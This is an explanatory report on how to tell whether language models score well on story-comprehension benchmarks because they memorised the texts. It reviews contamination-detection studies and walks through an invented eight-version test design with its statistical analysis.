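Dekoninck and colleagues fitted a smooth curve through the paired scores of 20 other models and an imaginary one that guesses at random. They then repeated the calculation on random resamples of the models and questions to see how much the excess could vary by chance. Llama 3 70B, for example, scored 69.0% on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, with an estimated excess of 6.6 points, but the lower 95% bound on that excess was only 3.2. A story test with a couple of hundred questions would give an even less precise estimate.

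### What the three comparisons detect

The reference benchmark can be a rewording of the original questions, a set of new questions of the same kind, or a different benchmark for the same ability. Dekoninck and colleagues call a model's excess score on the original syntax-specific contamination when the reference is a rewording, sample-specific when it is a set of new questions, and benchmark-specific when it is a different benchmark. The table applies the three comparisons to the hypothetical models from earlier sections. Each model scores 80% on the original stories and would score 60% without its advantage, and all the tests are equally hard.

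| Reference benchmark | A (remembers wording) | B (remembers plots) | C (has learned the test's structure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded stories | 20 points | 0 | 0 |
| New stories of the same kind | 20 points | 20 points | 0 |
| A related test | 20 points | 20 points | 20 points |

A tester who ran only the last comparison would find the same excess in all three models. To tell the models apart, the tester has to run all three comparisons and see where the excess first appears.

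Real models fit the table less neatly. Dekoninck and colleagues trained models on GSM8K, and among those that failed the rewording test, the excess over new problems was on average 2.28 times the excess over reworded ones. More than half of the gain therefore survived rewording, although many of these models had trained on the original wording. A gain can survive rewording without coming from summaries or paraphrases, and it may be partly verbatim if the rewording was light.

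For story tests, new items need to be based on new stories. If they were new questions about the same novels, model B would still have its memory of the plots, and its excess could vanish.

The third comparison, between related tests, has the loosest connection to memory. Microsoft's small model Phi-2 scored 58.9% on GSM8K, 36 points above the prediction based on its score on MathQA, a related test. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect the format was the cause. GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, while their version of MathQA required an immediate choice among options, which may have put a small model trained for reasoning at a disadvantage. Scores on a story benchmark that asks for a free explanation and one that asks for a single letter could differ for the same reason. Selection can also produce an excess. The top three models of their size on a public leaderboard in May 2024 each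 had a benchmark-specific excess of over 10 points on several tests, possibly because they were the best of thousands of entries on those tests.

### How well the method works

To validate ConStat, Dekoninck and colleagues trained 70 versions of two small models on questions from four benchmarks, then dropped nine whose training had gone wrong. Of the remaining 61, 46 had trained on the original questions and 15 on rephrased ones. The rewording test detected contamination in 89.1% of the 46. The test with new questions detected it in 98.4% of all 61, missing one model whose score was about 5 points too high. The best competing method detected it in 84.8% of the 46 and 70.5% of the 61, even though the researchers had tuned that method on questions they knew to be uncontaminated, which an outside tester would not have.

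ConStat also estimated the size of the excess accurately. Each model had trained on only half of a benchmark, so the true effect was how much higher it scored on that half than on the other. ConStat's estimates explained 94% of the variation in that effect. However, all 61 models were contaminated, so these figures don't show how often the method would wrongly flag a clean model.

The researchers applied the method to the 20 comparison models themselves, all from 2024 or earlier. They found no significant excess over reworded questions, but found four cases of an excess of 3 to 8 points over new ones.

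For famous fiction, H also includes the effect of any plot knowledge the comparison models share, so ConStat is better at detecting a model that knows an unusual amount than at measuring how much all the models know.

### Rewording by degrees

A single rewording may change too little to prevent recall. In *SPENCE*, Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues (2026) used benchmarks in which a model translates a question such as "How many singers do we have?" into a database query. They had GPT-5 write ten paraphrases of each question, then ranked the paraphrases by the number of changes needed to turn the original's grammatical structure into the paraphrase's. They then gave the original and paraphrased questions to six models.

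On Spider, a benchmark from 2018, accuracy fell from the first paraphrase onwards, and by ranks 8 to 10 every model had lost more than 10 to 15 points. On SParC and CoSQL, both from 2019, accuracy stayed about the same for the first few ranks and then declined. On BIRD, from 2023, it hardly changed. Safarzadeh and colleagues summarise the trend with Kendall's τ, which is −1 if accuracy always falls as the rank rises and 0 if the two are unrelated. τ was mostly between −0.6 and −0.95 on the three older benchmarks and between −0.46 and −0.11 on BIRD.

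They interpret this as a sign that models have memorized the older benchmarks. The release dates fit that interpretation, but all six models came out after BIRD too, so they could have trained on it. The benchmarks also differ in more than age, and the Spider questions may be harder to paraphrase without making them awkward. In a check of 100 Spider questions, people judged over 85% of the paraphrases equivalent to the originals. The paraphrases that weren't equivalent may have lowered scores a little, but they were no more common at high ranks, so they don't explain the downward trend.

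ConStat would probably not have flagged any of these models, because all six lost accuracy on Spider and the method attributes a loss shared by all models to the difficulty of the test. Safarzadeh and colleagues instead compare benchmarks, using BIRD as the control. Both approaches are reasonable, but they can lead to opposite conclusions from the same scores.

The graded method would suit stories, although a tester would need a different measure of distance for a whole page of prose. The first version of the kitchen scene might change "wiped the flour from her hands" to "brushed the flour off her hands", and the tenth might retell everything in a different order. If a model's score falls steadily as the rewording increases, but stays level when the tester rewords an unpublished story by the same steps, that would suggest memory for wording. Model B's score would stay level on both stories,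 since it remembers the plot.

### Novels published after training

The most direct way to rule out memory is to use stories the model cannot have read. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) introduced NoCha, a benchmark built from 63 novels and story collections published in 2023 and 2024, plus four classics. People who had read the books wrote 1,001 pairs of claims, each with one true and one false claim about the same event or character. The model reads the whole book and judges each claim separately. It gets credit only if it judges both claims in a pair correctly, so random guessing scores 25%.

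This scoring matters because some models favor one answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly rejected 83.5% of the false claims but accepted only 55.3% of the true ones, and it got 41.0% of the pairs right. The best model, GPT-4o, got 55.8% of pairs right. Other readers of the same books agreed with the answer key on 97.4% of single claims, which would mean getting roughly 95% of pairs right if their errors were independent.

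These scores are for models from 2024, but the comparison with the classics is still useful. If memory helped, the models should have done better on the classics, which were almost certainly in their training data.

| Model | Classics | Books from 2023 | Books from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.3% (11 of 15) | 56.7% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 66.7% (10 of 15) | 39.5% | 39.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 50.0% (24 of 48) | 48.8% | 50.0% |
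| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.9% (11 of 48) | 41.9% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.9% (23 of 48) | 45.7% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 31.2% (15 of 48) | 37.4% | 30.7% |

The two GPT models did better on the classics, though there were only 15 pairs. The other four models did about the same or worse. *CLIPPER* (2025) used the same kind of paired claims on 479 public-domain books and also found that likely exposure to the books made no difference to its baseline models' performance. This agrees with Chang and colleagues' finding that GPT-4's memory of a novel helped it date the book but not judge how much time passes in a scene. Summaries probably don't cover a detailed claim about one episode, and a model has less need of its memory when the whole book is in the prompt. The result might not hold for a question such as who the murderer is.

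### Unpublished and little-known stories

*Reading Subtext* (2024) used 25 stories from nine skilled writers who had never put them online, so a model could not have learned the text or an analysis of it. *STORYSUMM* (2024) used 32 stories by amateur writers on Reddit, chosen partly because hardly anyone would have summarised them. That guards against gist memory from summaries, but the stories were public, so a model may have trained on their exact words.

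Zhang and colleagues screened forty stories for memorization and had six models from 2026 replay them from partway through. In the original versions, 39 of the 40 stories resolve their central tension. Only seven of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved, and most stalled because the characters avoided irreversible steps. In one script, a secretary is offered a deal that would save her cousin. She accepts in the original, but in all six models' replays she neither accepts nor refuses. By the end, the replays' scores for plot intensity, resolution of tension and warmth of relationships had almost no correlation with the scores for the originals.

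One would expect this result from models that had no memory of the endings. It doesn't measure comprehension, since nobody asked the models to predict what the author wrote. The experiment also didn't include famous stories, so it doesn't show how much a remembered ending would have changed the characters' choices.

A tester can remove the questions that models answer from memory, instead of finding unknown books. *SagaScale* (2026), which contains 1,124 questions on 103 full-length novels, had several models answer every candidate question without the book and deleted any question that at least one of them got right. This also removed questions that were easy to guess. In a later check without the books, the best score was 11.7%. But this filtering can miss verbatim memory that a model recalls only when it sees the passage, and a later model may know more of the answers.

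### Why scores on new stories can mislead

One set of stories can be harder than another, and the resulting gap in scores can be as large as one caused by memory. In NoCha, the six commercial models got 56.4% of pairs right for historical fiction, 46.8% for contemporary fiction and 38.8% for speculative fiction, such as fantasy, although nearly all the books were new. A tester who compared famous historical novels with new fantasy novels might find a gap of about 18 points that had nothing to do with the models having read the famous ones.

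Text length also affects scores. Karpinska and colleagues tested Claude 3 Opus on stories from collections and found that it got 63.8% of pairs right when given only the relevant story, but 37.7% of the same pairs when given the whole book. In *Too Long, Didn't Model*, Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues tested seven leading models on plot, setting and elapsed time in novels, and found that none kept a stable understanding beyond 64,000 tokens. A short famous scene is therefore a poor comparison for a long new novel. According to Epoch AI, Fiction.liveBench cuts each of its 30 web stories to several lengths and keeps the question the same, so testers can see the effect of length directly. However, the stories come from a public website, so the models may have seen them before.

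**Genre convention.** A model can also answer a question about a new story from knowledge of similar stories. One false claim in NoCha was that a mystery novel gives no hint of how its first victim dies until chapter 11. GPT-4o correctly rejected it, citing a bloody handprint and a dripping murder weapon in the prologue. But the narrator mentions these only as typical of mystery novels, and the victim was poisoned. GPT-4o's explanations were wrong for 21.7% of the correct answers that Karpinska and colleagues checked.

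Newly written questions can have similar patterns. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) hid an answer option in each question and had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 fill it in. The models succeeded much less often on new questions than on established benchmarks, but they still succeeded sometimes, perhaps because they could infer the hidden option from the others.

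Comparing scores on old and new stories cancels out the effect of convention only if convention helps equally on both. It may help less on old mysteries, because some are famous for an unexpected culprit. A model that guessed from convention would do worse on those than on ordinary new mysteries, and the difference could hide a large gain from memory.

**Resemblance to older books.** A new novel can contain text that a model has already seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, matched four books from Llama 3.1's training data with later books by the same authors. They counted a passage as memorized only if the model gave it a higher probability than any passage of the new book. They paired *The Hunger Games* with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, which repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". The model had learned the poem, so they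 had to remove the quotations before comparing the books. By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, but almost nothing of another book, *Killer Instinct*.

Matching by author and series makes sense for measuring memory of wording, because it keeps style and subject similar, but it can distort measurements of memory for plot. The earlier novels in the series reveal who wins the contest in *Sunrise on the Reaping*, so a model with gist memory of them could name the winner without having seen the new book. Its score on the "unseen" novel would then be too high, and the tester would underestimate the model's memory. *Individualized Cognitive Simulation in Large Language Models* (2025) took its five recent novels from well-known authors, including Stephen King and Suzanne Collins, which carries the same risk if any of the novels continues a series. Some classics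 have no close match at all because, as Cooper and colleagues note of Sherlock Holmes, Arthur Conan Doyle will never write another story.

Adapted stories have this problem by design. *MuSeToM* (2026) tests how models revise a character's beliefs when new sights, sounds or smells appear, using stories adapted from two older benchmarks. It checked for contamination by prompting models to produce examples from those benchmarks and to continue the original stories from their first sentences, and found no sign of it. Both checks mainly detect memorized wording, so a model that can't reproduce the text could still have learned how false-belief stories usually go.

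*Uncheatable Eval* (2026), which scores models on how well they predict newly published text, cautions that a recent date alone does not make a test clean. Even a clean test becomes contaminated over time. Karpinska and colleagues have released only the NoCha claims about classic novels, but they can't keep the novels themselves private. For a model trained in 2026, the newer novels are two or three years old, with reviews and plot summaries online.

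*What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (2025) also started with new books, then replaced the names of characters and places to keep the test fair for future models. Replacing names may not be enough. When Karpinska and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from an earlier benchmark that had swapped the names in well-known novels, the model recognised the novels and identified the changes. Adding newer books to a benchmark works better, but each generation of models is then tested on different books, and a higher score may mean only that the newer books are easier.

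## A test design that separates wording, gist and inference

Renaming characters, rewording passages and switching to new stories can each lower a model's score for reasons other than making memorized text less useful. A tester can rule out some of these reasons by applying several changes to the same questions, both separately and together.

Suppose an evaluator has a test with five questions on each of 40 well-known stories, and each question offers five characters as possible answers. A model answers 168 of the 200 questions correctly, or 84%. The evaluator wants to know how much of that score depends on memory. The test, the model and all of its scores are invented.

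### Eight versions of each question

For the kitchen scene, in which Tobias has taken the cellar key, the evaluator would prepare these versions:

- **Original.** The published text.
- **Reworded.** Every sentence has new wording and structure, but the names and clues stay.
- **Renamed.** Ines and Tobias become Marta and Felix, and the rest of the text stays the same.
- **Reworded and renamed.** Both changes together.
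- **Reworded, new outcome.** The names stay, but Ines now keeps her coat on with one hand in the pocket, so the answer is Ines.
- **Reworded, renamed, new outcome.** The same scene with the new names, so the answer is Marta.
- **No passage.** The model gets only the title, the question and the possible answers.
- **New story.** An unpublished scene of similar length, genre and difficulty, with its own question.

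*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses a simpler version of this idea for mathematics problems. It compares paraphrased problems with problems edited slightly to change the answer. A model that relies on memory should keep giving the old answer after such an edit, and may fail on a paraphrase. For stories, the prediction about paraphrases holds only if the model remembers the wording. Kirchenbauer and colleagues note that models very often learn facts without memorizing any training document word for word.

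The table shows what to expect from a model that uses only one of the three routes.

| Version | Recalls wording | Recalls plot | Infers from the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Right | Right | Right if it follows the clues |
| Reworded | Fails | Right | Same as original |
| Renamed | Often right | Fails if it needs the names | Same as original |
| Reworded and renamed | Fails | Fails if it needs the names | Same as original |
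| Reworded, new outcome | Fails, with no preference for the old answer | Gives the old answer | Gives the new answer |
| Reworded, renamed, new outcome | Fails, with no preference for the old answer | Rarely gives the old answer | Gives the new answer |
| No passage | Mostly fails | Right | Guesses |
| New story | Fails | Fails | Same as original, if equally hard |

A real model usually combines the routes, so where the table lists "fails", its score would drop only to the level it can reach by inference. Two of the predictions about renaming are less certain than the rest. A model that recalls the novel's next line will get "Tobias" and must then work out that Tobias is now Felix, and one that knows the plot may still recognise the story from the cellar key and the coat.

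### The invented results

| Version | Correct answers | Old answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 168 (84%) | |
| Reworded | 162 (81%) | |
| Renamed | 132 (66%) | |
| Reworded and renamed | 128 (64%) | |
| Reworded, new outcome | 100 (50%) | 60 |
| Reworded, renamed, new outcome | 126 (63%) | 16 |
| No passage | 96 (48%) | |
| New story | 130 (65%) | |

After rewording, the model gets 12 questions wrong that it had answered correctly in the original wording, and gets 6 right that it had missed. McNemar's test uses only these 18 changes, because the 182 unchanged results give no evidence about the direction of the effect. If rewording made no difference, each change would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 6 would then be about 0.24, so chance could easily explain the drop. This exact form of the test is rather cautious. Fagerland, Lydersen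 and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found that a variant called the mid-p test performs well. It counts only half the probability of the exact split observed, which gives 0.17 here and leads to the same conclusion.

When the names in the stories are changed, the model gets 44 questions wrong that it had answered correctly, and gets 8 right that it had missed. If the questions were independent, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than once in a million. The model evidently does much better with the original names, but this result alone doesn't show why.

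When the outcome is changed but the original names are kept, the model picks the old culprit 60 times, although the text now points to someone else. Some of these answers could be ordinary mistakes, or the evaluator may have left in a clue against the old culprit. The renamed version has the same clues, so it gives an estimate of how often this happens. In that version, the model picks the old culprit, under a new name, only 16 times. It makes 74 errors there, and if they were spread evenly over the four wrong options, about 18 would be the old culprit, so 16 is close to what careless reading would produce. The other 44 answers with the original names are strong evidence that the model recognises the story and recalls what happened in it.

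Some researchers report this result as a memorization ratio, the number of old answers divided by the total number of old and new answers. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) applied it to factual questions. In the invented test, the ratio is 60/160, or 37.5%, with the original names and 16/142, or 11%, with new names. The new answer should be the same type as the old one. When the 2021 study replaced a number with text, its model still gave the original number at least 83% of the time, perhaps because the replacement did not fit the question.

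The ratio is also uninformative when the model may never have known the original answer, as *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out. The evaluator can deal with this by using the results from trials without the passage.

Without the passage, the model correctly answers 96 of the 200 questions about famous stories but only 46 of the 200 about new ones, so it must know many of the famous plots. Its score on the new stories is slightly above the 40 expected from guessing, perhaps because it knows the conventions of the genre. Suppose that 52 of the 60 old answers came from the 96 questions it could answer without the passage, and only 8 from the other 104. The model then gave the old answer to 54% of the questions whose answers it seemed to know and to 8% of the rest. This link between knowing an answer and repeating it is more convincing than either result alone.

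The 72 additional correct answers (168 minus 96) can't simply be credited to reading the passage, because the passage can also remind a model of a plot that it couldn't recall from the title, or make its answers worse. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared summaries of 25 well-known books that two models wrote from memory or from the full text. The summaries from the text were generally better, but for *Hamlet*, *Ulysses* and a few others, those from memory were rated higher in many of the comparisons. Another language model judged the summaries, which may have biased the results.

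The model scores 65% on the new stories, almost the same as its 64% on the famous stories after rewording and renaming. We would expect this if the two changes together removed most of the benefit of memory. This comparison is weaker evidence than the others because the new stories have different questions. Tighidet and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark, CofCA, for using different questions for its real and fictitious texts, since differences in difficulty could explain the whole gap in scores.

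The results give strong evidence that the model relies on content it recognises, mainly from the names, and little evidence that it relies on exact wording.

### Controls

These conclusions depend on the edited stories being as clear as the originals. To check this, the evaluator should give every version to people who don't know the stories, with each person reading only one version of a story. Jiang and Ferraro's three participants answered the same questions twice, first with the original names, so they may have remembered their first answers in the second round. The participant whose score dropped most was the only one who already knew the series. Familiar names may help people too, but one person's score isn't enough to establish that.

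If people do 8 points worse on the renamed stories, up to 8 points of the model's drop may have nothing to do with memory. The evaluator can also rename the characters in the new stories. Suppose this lowers the model's score on them from 130 to 126. The name change itself then seems to account for about 4 of the 36 questions lost on the famous stories, which leaves 32 to explain.

Someone also has to recheck the answer key for every version, because a new outcome can leave two defensible answers and a reworded sentence can drop a clue. Even after two people had reviewed each article in *MemoReason*, an audit found 15 subtly faulty questions, about 1.4% of the total. At that rate, the invented test would contain about three faulty questions, half as many as the net loss from rewording. Tighidet and colleagues also softened descriptions that could identify a subject without its name, such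 as "the greatest sprinter". In a renamed Sherlock Holmes story, the evaluator would have to decide whether to change "Baker Street" too, since it could identify the story.

The evaluator should use several rewordings, preferably by different writers, because a single one might be unusually clear or clumsy. Rewordings do not count as additional questions, so with four rewordings each, the evaluator still has only 200 questions on 40 stories. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) keeps paraphrases of one question together when it estimates uncertainty, because they are not independent.

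Many models choose their words partly at random, so their scores vary from run to run. According to *evalci* (2026), one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. The evaluator should therefore run the original version twice. If the model misses 9 questions on the second run that it got right on the first, and gets 8 right that it had missed, then losing 12 and gaining 6 after rewording could also be due to chance.

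Averaging several answers per question reduces this noise. In an example from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), averaging two answers per question cuts the variance of the score by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half. More answers can't cut it by more than two thirds in this example, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions. Miller advises against making the model less random just to get a steadier score, since that can change its behaviour and even increase the variation between questions. Averaged scores can be fractions, so the evaluator would compare average differences instead of using McNemar's test.

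### Uncertainty by story

A model that recognises a novel may answer all five questions about it from memory, so its answers to the 200 questions are not independent. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage, accounting for the shared passages made the standard error of one model's score about three times larger. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error grew by only 10%.

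McNemar's test has an adjusted form for grouped questions. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma*, a medical study that compared patients' answers with their relatives', gives the formula. When every story has the same number of questions, it simplifies to

χ² = (sum of d)² / (sum of d²)

where d is the number of questions lost on a story minus the number gained. A larger χ² means stronger evidence of a real difference.

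Suppose that after renaming, four stories have a net loss of four questions, five lose three, four lose two, three lose one, six gain one, and the other 18 have no net change. The sum of d is 36 and the sum of d² is 134, so χ² is 36²/134, or 9.7. If we treated every question as independent, the denominator would be the 52 questions that changed, and χ² would be 24.9. Accounting for the grouping of questions by story raises the probability of such a result by chance from less than one in a million to about two in a thousand, and widens the 95% interval for the loss from 11–25 points to 8–28 points.

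The drop after renaming is still clear, but the estimate is much less precise than it first seemed. The evaluator can also get an interval by resampling whole stories, much as Tighidet and colleagues resampled whole documents. This matters because results can vary from one novel to another. In *PRELUDE*, the test of invented character histories, Yu and colleagues found that adding passages from the Chinese novel *Demi-Gods and Semi-Devils* raised GPT-4o's score from 50.0% to 65.4% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 75.6% to 64.1%. On *The Count of Monte Cristo*, passages raised both models' scores by about 4 points. A test with many questions about only a few novels could easily give a misleading average.

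Eight versions allow many comparisons, and some will look significant by chance. The evaluator should choose the main comparisons in advance and adjust the p-values for their number. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, which compared five language models on the same 100 items, used the Holm adjustment, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. With six comparisons, a p-value of 0.002 for renaming would become about 0.01.

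### Reading a null result

The model may still use remembered wording, even though rewording caused only a small loss. If the changes are spread over the stories in a typical way, the 95% interval runs from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 8. The evaluator should decide before the test how small a loss would be negligible. If the limit is 5 points, the interval extends beyond it and the result is inconclusive. Confirming that a true loss of 3 points was below that limit would take about six times as many stories.

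Rewording may also have changed too little to stop recall. The evaluator can check this with passages whose original text the model can continue word for word. If the model still produces the novel's next line from the reworded passage, the rewording has failed. If the model can't recite any of the original passages, there may be little memory of the wording for rewording to block, although recitation tests can miss some.

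A third possibility is that the model remembers both the wording and the plot. When rewording prevents it from recalling the text, it can still answer from the plot, so its score hardly changes. The combined version can help detect this because new names make the plot harder to recall. In the invented results, rewording the renamed stories lowers the score only from 132 to 128, so there is still little sign that wording matters.

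### When two changes interact

If the effects of rewording and renaming add up, the model should get 6 + 36 = 42 fewer questions right on the combined version and score 126. The actual score is 128, so there is almost no interaction. But this estimate combines the noise in four scores, so a test with 200 questions could easily miss a moderate interaction.

Suppose instead that rewording alone had lowered the score to 162, renaming alone to 160, and both together to 126. Each change would have little effect on its own, but together they would lower the score by 42 questions. The model could probably recognise a story from either its wording or its names, and would fail only when it had neither. An evaluator who tested the changes only separately would have missed most of the reliance on memory.

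The combined loss can also be smaller than the sum of the separate losses. If rewording and renaming each lowered the score to 132 and both together lowered it to 130, the model might need both the original wording and the original names to recognise the story. Or either change alone might already have left the model with only what it can infer from the passage, so that adding the other had little further effect.

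*MemoReason* includes a similar comparison, on 400 questions whose answers stay the same when the facts change. Tighidet and colleagues replaced only the names, only the numbers and dates, or both:

| Model | Names only | Numbers and dates only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | −3.8 | −0.6 | −4.6 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −1.3 | −0.8 | −2.8 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | −1.7 | −4.5 | −4.0 |

For OLMo 3 7B Instruct, the effects of changing the names and changing the numbers and dates are roughly additive, and most of the loss comes from the names. For Qwen3.5 35B, most of the loss comes from the numbers and dates, and changing the names as well makes no further difference. The intervals are several points wide, so neither pattern is certain, but the patterns are a reason not to assume that every model relies on the same cues.

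### What remains ambiguous

The eight versions are more reliable for detecting that memory matters than for measuring how often it does, because the estimates differ. By the earlier formula, the fall from 162 to 128 when the reworded stories are renamed implies the model answered about 94 questions from memory. The results without the passage, corrected for guessing, suggest it knew about 65 answers, but changing the outcome produced only 44 extra old answers.

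In some stories, the model may have followed the text where it contradicted the model's memory. Familiar names may also have helped it keep track of the characters without supplying the answer, as seems to have happened in *MemoReason*. In other cases, it may have lost background that would have been legitimate to use, such as who is married to whom. The evaluator could test this by adding a short summary of the earlier story with the new names. If the score recovered, missing background would explain at least part of the drop.

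None of the eight versions can rule out that the model, like the hypothetical model C, has learned patterns specific to this benchmark. For example, if the question writers usually made the guilty character the last one to speak, the model's 65% score on new stories by the same writers could overstate how well it understands fiction in general.

To check this, the evaluator needs a related test written by different people, with a different format and different kinds of clues. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend a test on which the model scores well above chance. The evaluator also needs scores from people or other models on both tests, to allow for any difference in difficulty.

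### What to report

A report on such a test should state which skill the score is meant to measure. 84% is a reasonable headline figure for the claim that the model can discuss famous novels, since knowing the plots is part of that skill. If the claim is that the model can understand fiction it hasn't read, 65% is the better figure.

The report should also state what memory the model was allowed to use and quote the instructions, because benchmarks differ on this. The prompt for *PRELUDE* tells the model to consider both the passages and its knowledge of the book, while the prompt for *MemoReason* forbids outside knowledge. The model may not obey the instructions, but readers need to see them to tell whether using memory was a fault or part of the task.

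Finally, the report should give the score on every version, with the number of stories and an interval calculated by story. A single measure of the gap can mislead. In *MemoReason*, Llama 3.1 8B lost only 1.4 points on the fictitious articles, but it ranked seventh of nine models on them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked first and lost 3.4 points, which meant 1.78 times as many errors as on the original articles. For the invented model, a short summary might read:

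> The test measures how well the model can work out who did what in stories it has not read. We allowed general knowledge but not knowledge of the stories. The model scored 65% on new stories. It scored 84% on 40 famous stories, 81% when we changed their wording, 66% when we changed the names and 64% when we changed both. When we changed the outcome, the model gave the original answer to 30% of the questions if we kept the original names and 8% if we used new ones. We did not test whether the results apply to another benchmark.
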